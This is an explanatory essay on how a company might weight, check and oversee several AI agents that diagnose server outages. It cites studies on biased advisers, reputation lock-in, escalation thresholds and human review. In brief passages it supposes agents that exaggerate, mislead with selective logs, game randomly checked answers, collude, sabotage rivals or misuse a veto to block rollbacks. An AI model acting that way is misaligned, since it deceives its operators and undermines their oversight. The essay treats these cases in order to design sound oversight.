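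A company that can't measure an agent's bias exactly can still set a useful cap. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The best single cap is

1 − √((0.1² + 0.3²)/2) = 0.78

or 78 servers. The average loss is 0.033, compared with 0.031 if the company knew the bias each time and adjusted the cap. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* likewise finds that one cap for everyone is best when the manager dislikes large errors strongly enough.

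If the company doesn't know whether the agent wants too many servers or too few, it can set a minimum as well as a cap. For a bias of 10 in either direction, the limits would be 10 and 90. An agent that wants too few never asks for more than 90, so the cap does no harm there. Limits like these are more dependable than subtracting an estimated bias from the agent's advice, because the estimate may be wrong on a new topic or the agent may learn to compensate.

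### Evidence, rivals and penalties

The company needs fewer limits if the agent can prove what it says. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can hide facts about a product but can't fake them. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst when a seller stays silent, so sellers with good products show their evidence. Those who stay silent then look even worse, so sellers with the next-best products show theirs too, and so on until nearly everyone has.

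The company could apply this to the servers by renting none unless the agent shows logs that justify the number. An agent that wants too many servers would rather prove that 40 are needed than get none. This fails if the agent might have no relevant logs, because it may then show nothing simply because it has nothing to show. The company can check which files the agent opened to find out whether it had any. It should also retrieve the logs itself, since an agent that chooses which lines to show can mislead even if every line is genuine.

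When nobody can verify the evidence, advisers with opposing biases can help. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each funded by a drug company and biased towards its products. No single system shares the doctor's goals, but the biases cancel out if every relevant drug company has one. In the server example, suppose one agent wants b too many servers and another wants b too few. If the company rents a, the average of their losses is

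((a − θ − b)² + (a − θ + b)²)/2 = (a − θ)² + b²

The final b² doesn't depend on how many servers the company rents, so the average of the two agents' goals equals the company's goal. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted average of the advisers' goals matches the user's, competition between them can serve the user as well as one perfectly aligned adviser would. This guarantee doesn't apply if both agents want too many servers, because no weighted average removes the bias. It also doesn't apply to a single adviser with no competitor, the case that *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines.

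In experiments, a weighted mix of models came closer to human opinions on many survey questions than any single model did. Other tests simulated differently biased advisers by rewording one prompt up to 100 times, and the best mix again beat the best single adviser. But rewording a prompt doesn't remove a bias that comes from training, so real models may all share the same bias. The theory behind these tests also assumes that the advisers compete, but agents that can talk privately may collude. Agents with conflicting goals should only give advice, because they may sabotage each other's work if they have the power to act.

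In a version of the theory that is easier to use, the company tests every adviser on a range of cases and then hires only the one that leads to the best decisions, so an adviser that slants its answers too far risks losing the job to a rival. Collina and colleagues show that in equilibrium the company does about as well as it would with an aligned adviser, provided that some weighted average of the advisers' goals matches its own.

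Penalties can reduce exaggeration when the company later learns the right answer. Suppose the company rents whatever number r the agent recommends, and afterwards charges the agent k times its squared error. The agent then minimises

(r − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

and recommends θ + b/(1 + k). With k at 1, an agent that wants 30 extra servers asks for only 15 extra, and the company's loss falls from 0.090 to 0.023, which is better than a cap alone achieves. If checking is expensive, the company can check one rental in ten at random and make the penalty ten times as large, which gives the agent the same incentive on average.

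The penalty has to be something that affects the AI agent's behaviour, such as a lower reward in training, because an AI agent doesn't pay fines. It also has to depend on what technicians find, not on whether the recommendation looked reasonable, or it will encourage reward hacking. The company should check the recommendations it rejected as well as those it accepted, since an agent penalised only when the company follows its advice might prefer to give advice that nobody follows.

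Penalties don't work on questions that have no correct answer. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that models disclose when their own position is shaping their advice, but they cite research in which warning labels didn't reliably reduce a model's influence. The company can avoid much of the problem with the backup servers by deciding for itself how much a faster checkout is worth. It can then ask the network agent only how fast the checkout would run with 40, 60 or 80 servers, and technicians can measure those speeds.

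## Keeping authority open to revision

Penalties for exaggeration and weights based on track records work only if somebody finds out what the right answer was. But an agent's authority affects which answers people check. If the network agent earns a heavy vote this year, the company will choose next year's repairs based on its diagnoses, and those repairs will produce most of the new evidence about who is right. The agent can then keep its authority even after it becomes less accurate.

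### How early success becomes permanent

Suppose the company tries two agents on five outages each. One is right 80% of the time and the other 90%. About 8% of the time, the better agent gets three or fewer of its five right. If the weaker agent gets four right, the company relies on it from then on and checks only the diagnoses the company acts on. The weaker agent's record settles near 80%, the better agent's stays at 60% or below, and the company sees no reason to try the better agent again.

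Some designs for agent teams contain this loop. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent a reputation score that is a moving average of its past performance. Older results count for less over time, so an agent can recover from early mistakes. But the score also influences which agents get tasks, and an agent that gets none has no new results to change its score.

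*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly early choices can shape later ones. The experiment tested 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each. The agents took turns to pick four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics, and recommend the ones they liked. In some runs, each agent could see how many recommendations every song already had. In other runs, the agents could not see these counts, so the researchers could measure how popular each song was on its merits.

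When agents saw the counts, the first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its merit did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the songs were in random order, and for all 13 when the most recommended songs came first. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved back towards merit in the second half of 15 out of 16 runs. With AI agents, popularity did not move consistently in either direction.

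More capable models followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs were listed first. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs from the ones the AI agents judged, and the agents only read lyrics. Taste in songs also has no right answer, unlike the cause of an outage. Still, the experiment gives the company a reason not to show its agents one another's weights before they answer.

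### Results that nobody sees

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines a gap in the evidence about bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, the records don't show whether the algorithm was right.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. It was easy to test an AI system on loans that it would have refused but the loan officers had made, because the officers knew who repaid. There was no repayment record for loans that the system would have made but the officers refused.

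The company would face this gap if it let one agent approve or block software updates. Suppose the agent blocks 20 of 100 updates, and 2 of the 80 it releases cause outages. A rival would have released the same 80 and 12 of the blocked ones. Depending on how many of those 12 would have caused outages, the rival's failure rate could be anywhere from 2% (2 in 92) to 15% (14 in 92). The company can't tell from its records whether the 20 blocked updates were dangerous, so an agent that blocks far too much can keep an excellent record.

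Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences between judges. If courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can use the defendants whom the most lenient judge released to see how a stricter rule would have performed. This doesn't work for a rule more lenient than every judge. D'Amour describes a newer method that combines results from a randomised trial of two decision-makers to narrow the range of possible results for a third that has never made a live decision. For the blocked updates, the most direct solution is to install a few on a copy of the checkout and see what happens.

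### Models that train and grade one another

A favoured model can also influence the evidence through training. Companies often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger model, then use a strong model to grade the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same model writes the training answers and grades the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained students on each set of answers, and had all three models compare the students.

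Their measure compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the rates both judges give that student. If each judge awards its own student 62% of contests and the other judge awards that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%, because 62 is 24% higher than 50. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias isn't universal.

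The judges didn't knowingly favour their students, since they did no better than chance at identifying them. A simple classifier could tell which student had written an answer 82% of the time, which suggests that the students had picked up their teachers' style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style roughly halved the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini. The bias was also much smaller, at 8.9%, when the judge was another model in the teacher's series, and only 2.8% when it came from a different series by the same developer.

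Suppose the company trains its next agents on the network agent's old diagnoses and has the same model grade them. The new agents may score well because they write like the network agent. If the company then gives them votes, several agents will repeat the network agent's mistakes, and their grades will make them look accurate. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that resemble them, and here the company's training creates that resemblance.

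### Votes that collect in one place

Authority can become concentrated even if nobody manipulates the evidence. In liquid democracy, voters can cast their own vote or pass it to someone they think knows more, who can pass it on again. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) assume that people delegate only to someone who is actually more accurate, and show that the group can still do worse than if everyone voted directly.

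In their example, one voter is right 80% of the time and everyone else two-thirds of the time. With 101 independent voters, a plain majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If everyone delegates to the best voter, the group is right only 80% of the time, because each voter's sensible choice to delegate leaves the group without a hundred independent opinions. Kahng and colleagues prove that when voters decide separately whether to delegate, no rule can both beat direct voting in some large groups and avoid serious harm in all of them. A central rule that caps the number of votes one delegate can hold can do both, under mild assumptions.

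This has happened to people. Kahng and colleagues cite a report in *Der Spiegel* about a professor in the German Pirate Party who collected so many votes that his own vote "was like a decree". They also cite research finding that such powerful delegates usually voted reasonably. In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), Gölz, Kahng and colleagues suggest letting each voter name several acceptable delegates, so that the system can spread the votes among them.

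The loss is smaller when AI agents share many errors, because they have few effective votes to discard. But agents that always delegate stop producing their own answers, so the company can't tell when one of them has become better than the delegate.

### A rule that learns from mistakes

Computer scientists have a well-studied method for revising weights after every decision. Littlestone and Warmuth's version, the weighted majority algorithm, starts each agent with a weight of 1. Whenever an agent is wrong, the rule multiplies its weight by 1 − ε, where ε is the learning rate. The group takes the answer with the most weight behind it. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, show that with n agents

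group's mistakes ≤ 2(1 + ε) × best agent's mistakes + 2 ln(n)/ε

The proof tracks the agents' total weight. Whenever the group is wrong, agents with at least half the weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most 1 − ε/2 times its previous value. But the total can't fall below the best agent's weight, which shrinks only when that agent is wrong. The group therefore can't make many mistakes if the best agent makes few.

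The factor of 2 is unavoidable for a rule that involves no chance. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains that an opponent who can predict the group's answer can make it wrong every time, while two agents who always disagree are each wrong only half the time. Choosing one agent at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, removes the factor:

expected mistakes ≤ (1 + ε) × best agent's mistakes + ln(n)/ε

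If the best of four agents makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the learning rate is 0.1, the limit is 124 mistakes with random choice and 248 without it.

Freund and Schapire extended the method to losses of any size in an algorithm called Hedge, which multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. For small rates this is almost the same rule. The difference between the group's total loss and the best agent's is called regret. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives its limit over T decisions with K agents as proportional to

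√(T × log K)

if the learning rate suits the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions therefore allow only ten times as much regret, and the average regret per decision approaches zero.

The bound for multiplicative weights does not assume that the agents make independent errors or that their accuracy is stable, but it only guarantees a result nearly as good as the best single agent's. The weights also keep moving apart as the agents make more decisions, until the better agent has practically all the authority. The log-odds rule instead combines the agents, and the gap between their weights depends on how accurate they are, not on how many decisions they have made.

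### When the best agent changes

Suppose agent A is wrong on 10% of decisions and agent B on 30%. After 1,000 decisions A has made 100 mistakes and B 300. With a learning rate of 0.1,

log(A's weight / B's weight) = 0.1 × (300 − 100) = 20

so A has about 485 million times as much weight as B. Then the two swap. Perhaps the company has replaced its network equipment and only B's model knows the new kind. A is now wrong 30% of the time and B 10%, and each decision lowers the logarithm by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on average. The weights take another 1,000 decisions to become equal. Meanwhile the company follows A and makes about 300 mistakes, when B would have made 100.

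A different learning rate wouldn't shorten the delay. At 0.2, the logarithm would reach 40 instead of 20, but it would also fall twice as fast. Any rule that compares lifetime mistakes has the same problem. The regret bound doesn't reflect this problem, because each agent makes 400 mistakes over the 2,000 decisions and so does the group, so the group's regret is about zero. The company could have made only 200 mistakes by switching agents at the right time.

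One remedy is a floor under each agent's share of the weight. If B's share can never fall below 1%, A's weight is at most 99 times B's, and

ln(99)/0.02 = 230

so the weights are equal about 230 decisions after the swap. The floor has a small cost while A is still better, because a group that picks agents at random according to their weights will sometimes pick B.

| Lowest share allowed | Decisions until the weights are equal | Extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions while A is better |
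|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1,000 | About 0 |
| 0.1% | 345 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 230 | 2 |
| 5% | 147 | 10 |
| 10% | 110 | 20 |

A floor of 1% looks worthwhile here. It prevents about 150 mistakes after the swap and adds 2 mistakes per 1,000 decisions before it.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the group with the best sequence of agents instead of the best single agent. In the version known as fixed share, each agent passes a small fraction of its weight to the others after every decision. If A and B each pass on 0.02%, B's share settles at about 1% while A is better, and the weights become equal about 200 decisions after the swap. If the best sequence changes agents k times and has a total loss of L, Herbster and Warmuth's method loses at most an additional amount that grows like

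k log n + k log(L/k)

This doesn't depend on how many decisions the group makes, so a long period of success doesn't by itself make the next change harder.

### Checking the answers that lost

All these figures depend on the company learning whether each agent was right. If it checks only the answers it follows, B's weight can't recover through B's own successes, and the floor does little good. The company should therefore have technicians check a random sample of overruled answers.

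Only disagreements change the relative weights of A and B, because a decision that both get right or both get wrong changes their weights equally. After the swap, exactly one of them is right on 34% of decisions if their errors are independent. Checking one disagreement in ten means about 34 checks per 1,000 decisions, but the weights then move a tenth as fast, so the 230 decisions become 2,300. Counting each checked result ten times restores the average speed but makes the weights more sensitive to luck. Five checked results in a row in B's favor would raise its share from 1% to about 60%.

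The answers to be checked should be chosen at random. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses a scheme that collects feedback on an agent after every fixed number of uses, which requires fewer checks than reviewing every answer. But an agent that could count its uses could predict which answers would be checked and take care only with those.

An agent without a track record also needs trials. In a simulation of scientific publishing, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reserved some of readers' attention for exploration, which raised the chance of being read from 15% to 59% for papers by one kind of newcomer. In a simulated freight market where AI agents chose the carriers, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that newcomers got trials because established carriers turned down some loads. The company could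 create similar openings by limiting how many outages one agent may lead each month.

### Expiry dates and new tests

Old results should count for less over time, even if nothing seems to have changed. The company could halve the counts in each agent's track record every three months. With Li's formula, log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)), an agent that was right on 80 of 100 outages has a weight of 1.35. A year later, without new results, its record counts as 5 out of 6.25 and its weight is 0.98. The agent still has some authority, but less than one with a similar but more recent record. Agents that specialise in rare faults would lose weight simply because those faults are rare, so their records should fade more slowly.

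An updated model needs a new test immediately, because the old record belongs to a different model. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) analyses a system that discards what it has learned whenever the agents' abilities change. With M changes, the upper bound on the system's regret is √(M + 1) times as high as with none, so nine updates would roughly triple the bound. The analysis assumes that the system knows when each change happens. The company knows when it installs a new model, but may not know when a supplier alters one or when the network starts to fail in a new way.

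The company shouldn't erase a bad record just because an agent has a new version number. In the publishing simulation, generous starting scores gave people with poor reputations a reason to return under a new name. An updated agent could instead start with a low weight and earn more through its performance on recent outages, although a real improvement would take longer to have an effect.

The tests also need replacing. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) modelled how AI developers choose benchmarks. When no new benchmarks appeared in the model, all the developers ended up using the same one, however strong the penalty for overused benchmarks. A steady supply of new benchmarks did more to prevent this than the penalty did. The company can draw its new tests from last month's outages.

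### Who does the measuring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested adaptive weights in teams where three of the five agents were trying to mislead the others. After each question, a judge rated the team's answer and estimated how much each agent had contributed to it. The system then updated each agent's score:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

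A bad answer gets a negative reward, so the agents that contributed to it lose credibility. A dissenter that had no influence on the answer keeps its score, whereas Zhang and colleagues' fault-finding system would penalize it.

Giving these scores to the model that combined the answers raised accuracy in all but one of the reported comparisons, usually by 5 to 26 percentage points. But on school-level maths problems, a plain majority vote was more accurate than using the scores, even though most of the agents were hostile. Some hostile agents switched to the right answer during discussion, and Ebrahimi and colleagues think that errors in judging each agent's contribution sometimes gave credit to the wrong agents.

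When a much weaker model replaced GPT-4o mini, the judge in the main tests, the best team's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 54%. The agents were all small models following instructions to mislead, so a more capable agent might find ways to win credit that these agents missed.

The company should therefore choose a judge that the favoured agent can't influence, and that neither trained the agent nor learned from its answers. Neither the agent nor the team responsible for it should choose the test cases or edit the results. Even then, the company needs some grades from people. In Li and colleagues' tests, extra instructions to the judge didn't reduce its bias towards related models, but a correction based on a separate set of examples cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Such checks take technicians' time, and an outside tester may need access to confidential logs.

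### The case against constant revision

Frequent changes can move authority to a worse agent. Suppose one agent is right 85% of the time and another 80%, and the company always follows whichever did better on the last 20 outages. The worse agent will have the higher score about 26% of the time. If the company uses the last 200 outages instead, this falls to about 8%, but the company takes much longer to notice a real change in the agents' accuracy.

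*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) recommends a low learning rate when agents' abilities may change in unknown ways. In its simulations, half the standard rate gave the lowest regret whether abilities changed suddenly, gradually or repeatedly. But the paper measured regret against the best fixed set of weights, and the swap example shows that a group can do as well as those weights and still follow the wrong agent for 1,000 decisions. The result is therefore weaker evidence for slow revision than it appears.

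When new models keep arriving and the best one keeps changing, what the company learns from each test soon goes out of date. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) proves that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T to the power of 2/3 under these conditions, where T is the number of questions. A thousand times as many questions can then mean at least a hundred times as much regret, compared with about 32 times under the √T limit.

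Changing the lead halfway through an outage can also disrupt work, because two agents may restart the same service or each assume that the other has done it. Frequent tests give agents more practice at passing them, and if old results soon stop counting, an agent can rebuild its standing shortly after a serious failure. Ebrahimi and colleagues hid the contribution scores from the agents to make this kind of gaming harder.

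A company can collect evidence continuously but change the lead rarely. It could keep the current lead until a challenger has been right on at least 15 of 20 randomly chosen disagreements in which one of the two was right. A challenger that is only as good as the lead would pass about 2% of the time. B would pass about 78% of the time after the swap and almost never before it. Collecting 20 such disagreements takes about 60 decisions if technicians check every disagreement, and about 600 if they check one in ten. If a challenger passes, the change of lead should wait until the current outage is over.

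## Deciding how much an agent may do alone and when a person decides

A weighted vote picks the most probable cause of an outage, but that cause may still be too uncertain to act on. When the expert that is right 90% of the time disagrees with the other three agents, the group's best answer is right only 58.5% of the time. Those odds might justify restarting a program, but not wiping a server. The company needs a rule for when its agents may act alone and when they must ask a person.

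### When an answer is good enough to act on

Suppose the agents propose to wipe the checkout server and reinstall last week's software. If the update caused the outage, this saves $10,000 in sales. If it didn't, the wipe destroys order records worth $90,000. Let B be the benefit if the agents are right, H the harm if they are wrong, and p the probability that they are right. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

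p > H/(H + B)

Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, and doctors use it to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

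For the server, H is nine times B, so the threshold is 90%. If all four agents blame the update and their errors are independent, they are right with probability 99.1%. The wipe then gains $9,100 on average, so the agents can go ahead. If the expert blames the cable and the other three blame the update, the probability that the update is to blame is 58.5%. The wipe then loses $31,500 on average, so a person should decide.

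The agents may still have something useful to do while they wait. In the second case, there is a 41.5% probability that the cable is at fault. Moving traffic to another link would save $10,000 if the cable is at fault and cost perhaps $1,000 in slower service if it isn't, so moving it is worthwhile if that probability is above about 9%. The agents should therefore move the traffic, even though they think the update is the more likely cause.

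Shared errors can bring the 99.1% chance that a unanimous answer is right below the threshold. Suppose that in 5% of outages a misleading clue leads all four agents to the same wrong answer, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Even if their overall accuracies are still 90% and 70%, a unanimous answer is then right only 88% of the time, and the agents shouldn't wipe the server without asking. Real agents can do worse. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered medical exam questions separately. When all three agreed, they were right 80% to 94% of the time on an American exam, depending on the model, and 64% to 80% on a Vietnamese one.

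The company could check past unanimous diagnoses to see whether they are right often enough to meet the threshold, but it would need many cases. If the threshold is 90%, agents whose unanimous diagnoses are right exactly 90% of the time would still get 29 in a row right about 5% of the time, so a shorter perfect run is weak evidence that they exceed the threshold. For a 99% threshold, the company would need a perfect run of about 300.

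### The cost of asking

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the company can also pay someone to decide. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses this choice. If a mistake costs w and a person's time costs c, an agent should act alone only when p is above 1 − c/w. When a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%.

This assumes that the person is always right. If she is right with probability q, asking costs c + (1 − q)w on average, and the threshold becomes

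q − c/w

Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad as having to ask the on-call engineer. In the split case, where the agents' answer has a 58.5% chance of being right, they should ask her only if she is right more than 68.5% of the time on similar cases. Her record on easy outages is a poor guide, because outages that divide the agents may be hard for her too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a similar choice in which the agent asks a stronger model instead of a person.

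The company shouldn't leave the threshold to the agents' own judgment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its decisions. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. By the same estimate, two other models would hand over most decisions even if they were certain to be right. Without the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

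Telling a model what mistakes cost helped most when the model also reasoned at length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A specially trained model reached 100%, but its prompt included the accuracy figure, so it only had to do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the same arithmetic using measured track records.

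### Power to act and power to stop

Stopping an action usually takes much less evidence than starting one. If the agents need to be 90% sure before they wipe the server, a 10% chance that they are wrong is enough to stop them. The network agent's lone diagnosis, at 41.5%, is too weak to justify a drastic repair of its own but easily strong enough to stop the wipe. The company can therefore let more agents stop an action than start one.

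Suppose each of four agents notices 70% of dangerous actions and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones. If any of them can veto an action, a dangerous one gets through only when all four miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But all four must also allow a safe action, so they block 18.5% of safe actions (1 − 0.95⁴).

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agent checks | 30% | 5% |
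| Any one of four can block | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| Two of four must object | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Three of four must object | 34.8% | 0.05% |

*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that anyone who measures such a check must report both how often it passes bad work and how often it rejects good work, since a check that rejects everything never passes bad work but is worthless. Requiring two objections lowers both error rates compared with relying on one agent.

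Whether a single veto is worth the extra delays depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous, letting any agent block an action stops 0.76 more dangerous actions than requiring two objections, but also blocks about 170 more safe ones. The single veto is then worthwhile only if missing one dangerous action does more harm than about 225 needless blocks. That could easily be true of deleting a customer database but is unlikely to be true of restarting a service.

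These figures also assume independent errors. If the four agents are copies that always overlook the same dangers, they still miss 30% even when each has a veto. A veto is most useful when held by an agent with different evidence or training.

An agent with its own goals can misuse a veto as well. If the network agent is instructed to keep new releases online, it could block every rollback. A veto should therefore pause an action until someone has looked at it, not cancel it for good. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automated check that works a little like this. After a block, the agent can look for a safer route or ask the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

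### Using disagreement to decide when to ask

Disagreement among the agents' answers before they talk is also an easily collected sign that a case needs a person. In the medical experiment, the agents voted, read a summary of one another's analyses and voted again. On the American exam, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when the first vote had split two to one. A system that uses only the final vote cannot distinguish these two groups.

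Nguyen Van and colleagues also measured how often a wrong final answer had less agreement behind it than a right one, counting ties as half. Across both exams, the rate was 62% to 69% for the first votes and 54% to 57% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement became a weaker sign of correctness because dissenters switched to the majority's answer whether or not they were right. Dissenters with the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong one 59% to 72% of the time. In a simulation where only mistaken dissenters switched, agreement remained almost as strong a sign of correctness as before the discussion.

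With one model, Qwen3-32B, setting aside the fifth of questions with the least agreement gave an error rate on the rest of 10.2% using the first votes and 15.5% using the second, compared with 16.7% when no questions were set aside. Skipping the discussion whenever the agents' first votes agreed changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points and cut the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

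Comparing agents' reasons can reveal problems that counting their votes would miss. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorts the judgments of AI content moderators by whether they reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons. Sorting them this way was better at finding posts that divided human reviewers than measuring only the amount of disagreement. The method has not yet been shown to improve reviewers' decisions. Still, if two agents both blame the cable but one says it is cut and the other says it is overloaded, the company has a good reason to inspect it before approving a repair.

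### How well people decide

Asking a person helps only if she notices what the agents got wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code and replaced one of its permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

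These figures come from the company that sells the check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this study. But users also seem to approve requests without much thought in ordinary use, where they approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, so people may review a few important decisions much better than a long series of small ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

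Sending everything to a person can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, but Anthropic's testers also got worse as requests accumulated. If any one of four independent agents could veto an action, the engineer would have to review 185 of every 1,000 safe actions, compared with 14 if two agents had to object.

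Even a fresh reviewer may trust a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

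The problem gets worse as the gap in knowledge grows. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. An engineer may approve a forty-step diagnosis because she can't follow it. She is more useful if she can send a technician to test the cable, because that gives her evidence the agents didn't have.

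The person deciding should also record her own diagnosis before reading the agents' diagnoses. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures using ten sets of recorded judgments, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In one procedure, a person saw the AI's advice and decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who hadn't seen the advice broke any tie. The second procedure was more accurate by about 4.5 points.

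When correct advice contradicted people's first view, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The tiebreaker did worse when the AI was wrong, siding against it in only 47% of disagreements, while people who received advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. The tiebreaker procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It needed a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases.

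This procedure is a majority vote among three, so like other plain votes it can waste the knowledge of a very good agent. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the two people are each right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent, the company would do better to follow the agent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, if people double-count information they share with the AI, an AI above some level of ability does better alone than a person it advises.

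### Choosing between AI advisers that disagree

The engineer often has to choose between agents instead of accepting or rejecting one answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a trivia tournament where 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI teammates. The players gave an answer, saw their AI teammates' suggestions, and then gave a final answer. When both AI teammates offered the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AI teammates disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of the AI teammates was right.

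The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 77.6% for someone who always knew which AI teammate to follow. Their success at choosing between disagreeing AI teammates rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Stated confidence helped little, since teams that relied on it were right 52.3% of the time. When one AI teammate confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

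The players improved because they soon found out who had been right. An engineer who handles a few disputed outages a year won't get that practice, so the company should show her each agent's track record on similar faults and let her rehearse on old outages.

It should also show her the dissent. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. When three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people who had started with the right answer kept it in 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task. When one adviser dissented from a wrong majority, they kept it in 60% to 75% of cases.

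Dissent also made people less willing to follow a majority that was right. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, but five gave no further benefit. When five advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it. For the outage, the engineer probably needs the case for the update, the case for the cable and the evidence for each, rather than four separate opinions.

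People sometimes choose an adviser that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people choosing which AI to ask picked one that agreed with both their values and their decision less often than one that shared their values but recommended a different decision. The company could therefore let the engineer question the dissenting agent directly.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but probably not an agent that repairs an online shop. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too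 much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

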